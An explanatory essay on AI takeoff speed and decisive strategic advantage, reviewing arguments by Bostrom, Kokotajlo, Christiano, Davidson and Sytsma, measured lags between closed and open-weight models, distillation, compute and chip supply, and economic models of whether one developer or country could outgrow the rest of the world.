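Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence compares the length of the takeoff with the usual lag between rival projects. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the lag in past technology races has often been months or years. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader finishes it before the next project begins its own. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time. A takeoff of intermediate length could go either way. The comparison assumes that the time lag stays roughly constant, so it suits separate growth better than pooled growth.

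Bostrom also expected a leader to pull away after what he called the crossover, the point at which most of a system's improvement comes from its own work. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group discussion of his book, pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is then improving about as fast.

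A long lead does not guarantee domination either. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union. One participant in Grace's discussion argued that an early nuclear attack could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace found domination plausible for a country as large as the United States but thought it would have been hard for any small group involved.

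### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Many people concluded from Bostrom's comparison that a gradual takeoff would leave several developers still competing. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, while accepting for the sake of argument the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

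Kokotajlo argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of about 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead would have given then.

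In Kokotajlo's model, a project can pull far ahead without out-inventing all the others combined. Each project can use every public idea plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret ideas has the most to work with, and its secret store grows fastest. He expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because spying depends on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Investors, a parent company or a government could fund a project through several years of secrecy. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

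Kokotajlo imagined a one-year lead narrowing to six months and equated those six months with 15–150 years of progress in the industrial era. This is an arithmetic error, because a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives 5–50 years. Six months would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a deeper flaw and withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead counted in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a developer needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but they remain three seconds apart.

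He then supposed that the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public sources, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. If knowledge grows at a steady percentage rate until it is 100 times as large, the leader's surplus of ideas grows at a tenth of that rate and ends up 1.6 times as large. Over the same period, a one-year lead shrinks to about six days. The ratio of the leader's stock of ideas to the follower's also falls towards 1, so the follower gains on both measures even though the absolute gap in ideas grows.

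Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. By the same calculation, a one-year lead would shrink to about two weeks, so the company would have to use its advantage early. He also still believed that secrecy helps a leader and that large companies find ways to slow competitors, such as lobbying for regulation that makes it harder to enter the market.

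A reader of the review suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up with technology, which would let a developer hoard more ideas as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. In the equation for a small lead, the question is whether δ rises with g.

### The case for many competitors

Christiano's main objection to Kokotajlo was that a company that hoards its technology gives up revenue it could spend on research and computers, and so falls behind rivals that sell theirs. Investors can support a secretive company for some years in a slowly growing economy, but if AI made the economy grow very fast, a backer who was rich one year could be relatively poor a few years later. A company can avoid part of this dilemma by selling a service without revealing how it works, as Google does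 with its search engine.

Scale was another obstacle. In Grace's discussion, Christiano considered a team with a budget of $1 billion. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, making it equivalent to a $1 trillion team, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Developers have grown since then. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reported that leading developers would soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each. A company that starts with $50 billion needs only a 20-fold gain to reach $1 trillion.

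Christiano allowed for exceptions. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely, especially if others saw the change coming, since they would bid up the price of that ability beforehand. He also agreed with Kokotajlo that a major country, unlike a company, could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Hanson argued that imitation and trade erode a pioneer's advantage, which also makes it more likely that many competitors survive.

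In 2025 researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued that the type of feedback loop affects how concentrated power becomes. In a software loop, AI improves algorithms on existing chips, and a single company could keep the whole process in its own data centres. If the loop also depends on better chip designs, it involves the firms that design and make chips. If it requires many more chips and factories, it involves much of the industrial economy, so more companies and countries have a part in it.

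Hyperbolic growth that runs through hardware is less likely to favour one developer than growth of the same order in software, in large part because hardware gains are more widely shared. A chip maker that achieves a breakthrough usually sells the new chip to several developers, whereas a company can keep a better training method secret. A developer can still keep some of the gain from hardware if it designs its own chips or buys up a new generation in advance. The software loop is also the fastest, which leaves rivals less time to imitate.

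### How far behind the followers are

Most published measurements compare closed models, which developers offer only through their own services, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The usual method is to measure how much earlier a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a test.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to an index designed to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been at 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

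The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. The lag at earlier releases followed no steady trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Open-weight models lag further behind in some fields than in others. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured hacking and other cybersecurity skills for Epoch AI in October 2026. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested earlier models and found that the gap had narrowed since 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its successive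 estimates of the lag, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete.

| Source | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Ergo) |
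| AISI, 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months for most of the year |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Public tests probably understate the lag, because developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on those with public data and 8–10 months on those with private data. It also finds that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

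By Mozilla's figures, open models lag closed models by 4.4 months, and the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If that doubling time fell by half, the same lag would mean a larger capability gap, with closed models handling tasks about 3 times as long. Mozilla also estimates that task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Epoch AI's estimates of the lag show no sign of this.

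The leading closed models are closer in capability to one another than to open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released less than eight weeks earlier. The three companies would be expected to stay nearly level if they copied advances as fast as a leader's advantage compounded, though similar budgets and methods could produce the same result.

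### How followers catch up

Followers narrow the gap by copying methods, recruiting staff and training on a leader's output. Copying can be quick even when the leader publishes little. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, some using several times less computing power. Just knowing that something is possible helps, because rivals then put effort into it.

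Training on the output of a stronger model, which developers loosely call distillation, seems to help followers most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold.

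Distillation has limits, however. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 94% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%. On a harder test, a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 29%, against R1's 80%. Distilled models may also do well on particular benchmarks without matching their teacher more generally, and a follower usually has to run its own trial-and-error training to build a model that can reason in many settings.

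These channels help leaders as well as followers, so they narrow a gap only if they help followers more. Researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions, and a leader can study an open-weight model as easily as anyone else. A follower that understands a new method on the day of its release may still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving. Epoch AI doubted that all the channels together could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

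Imitation could explain why the lag has stayed at a few months, if it offsets the follower's slower growth. Suppose p is 1, the leader grows at 1.4 a year, and a follower with fewer chips would grow at only 1.0 on its own. Without imitation, the follower would keep falling further behind. If imitation alone would halve a lead in six months, the leader settles at 1.33 times the follower's level, a lag of about 2.5 months. Under this explanation, the lag could widen quickly if the leader found a way to stop the copying.

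SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, has compared open and closed models since 2023, setting the best result of each period at 100. Meta's open Llama 2 scored 40 against 76 for OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 the open DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. New closed models have then reopened the gap. A single measurement is therefore a poor guide to the trend, because it depends on whether the leader or the follower released a model last.

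### Models that developers keep to themselves

Published lags compare release dates, but a developer can use a model internally long before it sells access. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real lag is the published lag plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower kept its own model private. If Anthropic had used Claude Fable 5.1 internally for four months before release, and Moonshot had used Kimi K3.1 Pro for one, the 64-day lag in early November would have been about five months.

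Withholding a model also slows imitation, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. A leader that develops a much better AI researcher could use it internally and sell only a weaker version, which would lower δ just as g rises. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that leaders' use of their own AI for research gave them noticeable but not decisive gains, and expected these gains to grow within a few years. The gains could widen the gap even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same.

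Even if rivals' public models are only a few months apart, one company could therefore have a much larger hidden lead, and outsiders cannot rule this out from benchmark scores. A company that keeps a model secret gives up the revenue from selling it, but that loss is easier to bear the more the model helps the company's own research.

### Chips, power, staff and customers

Developers compete for advanced chips, electricity, researchers and customers, and a leader that took enough of any of them could make its lead permanent. But none of these yet has a fixed total, as the molecules in a flow reactor do.

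Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a developer whose share of new chips halved in a year would still get 25% more of them than the year before. To leave rivals with fewer new chips, a leader would have to raise its share faster than the supply grows. Christiano argued that buying more computing power than all competitors combined would take a large fraction of the world's spending on it, and rivals with rich investors can bid against the leader. Long contracts for chips and power could still delay rivals, because factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build.

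A shortage of chips already limits some followers. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains how open weights help a developer that is short of chips. Other organisations can run the model on their own machines, so it can reach far more users than Moonshot's chips could serve. The release also gives every other developer with the hardware to run it a model only a few months behind the leaders.

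Leaders can more easily outbid rivals for staff. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. But a rival that loses a researcher keeps what that person has already built, and researchers who leave the leader take their knowledge with them. If AI systems took over research, staff would limit progress less and computing power would limit it more.

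Not all customers need the best model. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Developers that are behind can therefore still earn revenue, although the leader probably keeps the customers with the hardest and best-paid work. To that extent, the developers' growth is not limited by the same pool of customers.

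The leader might instead use its capability to break into competitors' systems or persuade a government to restrict them. A few months' lead in hacking could matter a great deal, since even a follower's model is dangerous. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A developer with a better model could have found the same weaknesses earlier, but using them against rivals would be a crime and would invite retaliation from governments that have far more coercive power.

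Governments can cut off a rival's supplies more effectively than a company can. American export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, although some get smuggled chips or rent computing power abroad. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

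## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

One country can outgrow others, as one AI developer can, but an economy also needs factories, mines, workers and trading partners. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. Such a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson's conclusions were tentative, and he set aside military questions to focus on the economics.

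### The same growth law for every country

In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years, so two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects growth to speed up after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do both mental and physical work. Countries could then spend output on AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much. To model the case where it does, he assumes that every country follows the same hyperbolic growth law, with growth order 2 and the same rate constant. If no trade or technology crosses borders, the country with the largest starting output ends up with almost all of the world's output.

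In his example the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's, which at today's 3% growth puts it about 14 years ahead. The time lag stays at 14 years as growth accelerates. If output eventually doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

The figure of 128 is based on output doubling every two years for the whole 14 years. Under the hyperbolic law the ratio is smaller, because the follower is still on the slower part of the curve. It equals 1 + L/(2D), where L is the time lag and D is the time the leader's next doubling will take. With a lag of 14 years and a doubling time of two years, the leader is only 4.5 times as large and has 82% of the combined output. For the leader to have 99%, its doubling time would have to fall to about 26 days.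 Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, so the argument could still be right, but only if growth becomes that fast or rapid growth lasts as long as the lag.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

When countries trade, each one's growth depends on their combined output, so the competition is between trading blocs. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while the other countries kept trading with each other, their bloc would have the other 75% and outgrow it. A country or bloc can therefore outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output.

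Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain its way from 25% of world output to a majority by dealing with other countries one at a time. If talks failed, its share would shrink towards zero, so it would be negotiating from a weak position. A natural deal would split the gains so that every country's share stayed the same. A century of trade has also not given the United States a majority.

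Even a majority is a weak position if it is small. The hyperbolic formula gives the growth a leader needs before it has 99% of world output:

| Leader's starting share | Growth needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2,400-fold |
| 60% | 196-fold |
| 72% | 62-fold |
| 90% | 12-fold |

If output hits a ceiling before then, the rest of the world catches up at the ceiling with a substantial share intact.

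Davidson uses the industrial revolution to argue that a leading country could pass 50% of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3, and the same eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, or a 72% share. China, with about 20% of world output, would reach two thirds. The analogy is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries, more than half of them before industrialisation. Britain was also small enough to need only a modest share of the world's raw materials and customers, while a country approaching 72% would need most of them.

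Forecasts for AI that falls short of AGI would not bring the United States close to 50% of world output. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, lists estimates that AI will raise output by between 1% and 45%, mostly within about ten years. If the United States alone received the full 45%, its share of world output would rise only from 25% to 33%. The report leaves AGI out of its analysis but cites Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate that AI able to do every human task would make the economy grow by 45% a year. If only the United States grew that fast and the rest of the world grew at 3%, the United States would pass 50% in a little over three years. The argument therefore depends on one country having AGI for several years before others do.

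A bloc might start closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output. That total would fall just below half if the EU's share were 14%, the Council of Economic Advisers' figure for 2025, instead of Davidson's 15%.

The threshold is exactly half only if every bloc has the same rate constant k. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster because they may be able to reinvest more of their output and be more willing to ignore environmental rules. A bloc with a rate constant 1.5 times its rival's would win with more than 40% of world output.

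### The cost of going it alone

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on specialised work in many countries and on machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuits with light. A country that cut off trade would have to reinvent much of this technology. Davidson supposes that a sudden break would cut every country's output to a third. In that case, a leader with more than half of world output would keep its share and still be on course to outgrow the others.

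He thinks a leader might accept this loss of output because it would be brief if the economy were doubling every year or every week. Under hyperbolic growth, a country whose output falls to a third needs four times its former doubling time to recover, which is four years in the first case and four weeks in the second. A leader could also withdraw from trade gradually so that its output never fell, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate a deal that preserved its lead.

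The reply depends on the break hurting both sides equally. A leader with 60% of world output loses its majority if its output falls by a factor more than 1.5 times as large as the factor for the rest of the world. Suppliers would also have bargaining power. Davidson later pointed out that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company and wait six months to deal with a rival.

### Keeping technology at home

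Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by copying technology, and he expects copying to continue after AGI. Rivals could still distil AI models and take apart any chip or robot they obtained.

A government trying to outgrow the world would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. A sale enriches both the seller and the buyer, but other firms in the buyer's country learn from it without paying. In principle the government could charge for what they learn, but this would take impressive coordination, and competition among American firms would work against it.

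AGI would also give companies a strong reason to sell abroad. American AI could supply abundant mental work, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use German factories to build better robots. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany, so industry stays spread around the world. Banning such sales would cost American companies revenue and could drive their customers to Chinese competitors.

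History supports the objection. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo recalls that spies and entrepreneurs got plans and expertise past the customs officials. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that past shifts in power favoured the countries best able to spread a new technology through their own economies, not those that pioneered it. If Ding is right, the country with the best AI may not be the one whose output grows most.

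Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks a coalition is most likely to try this, with the United States and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips against authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power might also try, using obedient AI systems to run the government and stop unwelcome trades.

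### Does copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo replied that leaks, spying and imitation happen at human speed, extending his 2019 claim about leaks and spies. If the leader progressed at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new product is made, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected spying to become harder once AI systems replaced the people who know the secrets.

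Davidson answered that AI that designs products 100 times as fast should also copy them about 100 times as fast, because a copier starts with extra clues, such as the finished product. But he was imagining followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining followers with no AI, or with AI that was months out of date.

Kokotajlo drew on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that he co-wrote, to estimate that when the leader's research runs at 100 times human speed, a project six months behind would still have AI worse than the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow. But he expected the software gains to level off, after which followers would get equally good AI and could catch up if industrial growth still had years to run. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industry by then,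 and thought that even a country as small as Israel might manage this with a six-month lead.

Both positions are guesses about AI that does not exist yet, but the disagreement has narrowed to how many months behind the followers are and how quickly factories can multiply, both of which one could measure.

### Breakaways, space and nuclear weapons

A successful breakaway might lead to more. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the winners could outgrow the other 25, and by the seventh round only two people would be left. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that members might take the risk, use AI to make binding promises, or share an ideology that no smaller faction could replace. A single country has the simplest protection, since its government can stop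 part of the economy from splitting off.

A lead in output still ends when the leader reaches the limits of technology and the others catch up. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, its share would no longer depend on being ahead in technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of output could take more than 60% of the resources, because rivals would see the danger and might resist. The argument therefore explains how a country could keep its dominance better than it explains how a country could gain it.

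Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he calls the idea "strikingly plausible". A company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to build more factories and machines than everyone else owns before a competitor caught up. He puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. To match that in nine months, a company starting with $1 trillion would need to double its capital every month. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He later judged the scenario more plausible, because the company's AI would keep improving while it built, but he still thought it would probably fail.

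Economic dominance would not necessarily bring political control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, objected that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A country with a large enough technological lead might eventually be able to disable a rival's weapons, but economic growth alone would not give it that ability.

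### Sytsma's model of three gaps

Davidson's equation tracks only output. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following bloc whose economies differ in three ways. Sytsma calls the outcome a "decisive economic advantage", meaning that economic feedback keeps widening an early lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The term doesn't imply that the leader can coerce anyone.

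The model tracks the gap in the quality of the two blocs' technology (q), the gap in how widely they use AI (d) and the gap in the hardware that runs it (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

dq/dt = a q + b × (the smaller of d and h)
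dd/dt = c q + e d − u × (the excess of d over h, if any)
dh/dt = m y + f h

Here y is the income gap. The constant b measures how much developers learn from the use of their AI, c measures how much improvements in AI increase its use, and m measures how much extra income goes into hardware. The constant u measures how strongly a hardware shortage limits use. In the simulations, e and f are always negative because followers imitate and invest.

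The constant a determines whether a technology gap tends to widen or narrow. It is positive if better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to outweigh the follower's imitation, and negative if imitation is the stronger effect. If a is positive and nothing else affects the gap, the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's grows as a double exponential, which Ord places between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

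If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the gaps shrink only if both of these conditions hold:

a + e < 0 and a e > b c

The second condition can fail even when a is negative. Suppose a and e are both −0.2, so that each gap on its own would halve in about 3.5 years, and b and c are both 0.9. Then a e is 0.04 and b c is 0.81, so the condition fails. Wider use improves the leader's AI, and better AI spreads further. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. With these values, the logarithmic gaps eventually double about once a year.

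A hardware shortage breaks that loop but allows another. The leader's extra income buys more hardware, which lets it use more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income again. With quick investment, the gaps then shrink only if

a + f + m < 0 and a (f + m) > b m

With a and f at −0.2, b at 0.9 and m at 0.1, the second condition fails (0.02 against 0.09). The logarithmic gap still grows, but it takes about 4.5 years to double. Hardware shortages can therefore slow a leader down and still protect its lead. Slow investment delays the income gap, but when hardware is plentiful, slow investment does not affect whether the gap grows.

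### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values for the constants drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start lasting between 3 and 24 months:

| Length of head start | Gaps shrink: fast / slow investment | Income gap reaches 100-fold: fast / slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
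| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but barely changes how often the gap shrinks. In the remaining runs the gap grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive a, meaning self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 runs reached it through the hardware loop and two through the development flywheel. In Sytsma's summary of the work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to the 100-fold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without.

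He then tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger of two policies, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's technology and limits its hardware. At full strength it prevented a 100-fold gap in 11.5% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and 92.8% of the runs without it, though the second figure comes from only about 80 runs. Limiting the leader's markets abroad prevented the gap in only 0.8% and 19.3% of runs, respectively. Strong denial worked better when it began at a smaller gap, preventing about a quarter of the extreme outcomes even with self-reinforcing technology.

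### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs had self-reinforcing technology. With the ranges he chose for the other constants, every positive *a* makes the gaps grow. Convergence was therefore possible in at most about 38% of runs, and the finding that extreme gaps usually involve self-reinforcing technology partly follows from the range he chose for *a*.

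About 78% of the runs with a positive a reached a 100-fold gap, against about 5% of the runs with a negative a. These separate results are more informative than Sytsma's overall figure of 51%, which depends on how likely a positive a is assumed to be. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology (a positive a) a 10% chance would expect a 100-fold gap in about 13% of cases, and someone who gave it a 25% chance would expect one in about 24%. Sytsma's checks varied the constants by 20% around a few examples, so they don't test the assumed chance of a positive a.

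The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by 1.4 logarithmic units a year and assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast. He counts half of the extra progress as relevant and a quarter of that as lasting, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53 a year. But this is the speed at which the technology gap widens, and in the model that speed is a times the size of the gap. The result therefore equals a only when the gap is one logarithmic unit, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At a tenfold lead, setting a to 0.5 widens the gap more than twice as fast as his calculation supports.

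Catch-up in the model also doesn't strengthen as the gap grows, although a country further behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if it did, divergence would be rarer, and gaps that now grow forever would become large but finite. Suppose a is 0.1, and each unit of the logarithmic technology gap lowers it by 0.05. Leaving the other loops aside, the gap would stop growing at 2, when the leader's technology is about 7.4 times the follower's. Catch-up could also weaken as the gap grows if the leader's technology became too advanced for the follower to use.

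Denial may likewise do little against self-reinforcing technology because its assumed effect on a is small. The weak, medium and strong versions lower a by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Since positive values of a are spread evenly up to 0.50, these reductions would turn a negative in 4%, 8% and 12% of the runs where it starts out positive. The policies prevented extreme gaps in 3.0%, 6.2% and 11.5%, close to those shares. A measure that cut a by 0.2 might do far better. It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's hardware. The chip controls now in force go the other way, with the leader, the United States, restricting China.

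The model contains only two blocs and leaves out trade in goods, so it cannot test Davidson's 50% threshold. It also measures income per person, while his argument concerns total output. A country with 100 times the average income per person in the rest of the world would produce about 80% of world output if it had 4% of the world's people, roughly the American share, but only about 9% if it had 0.1%.
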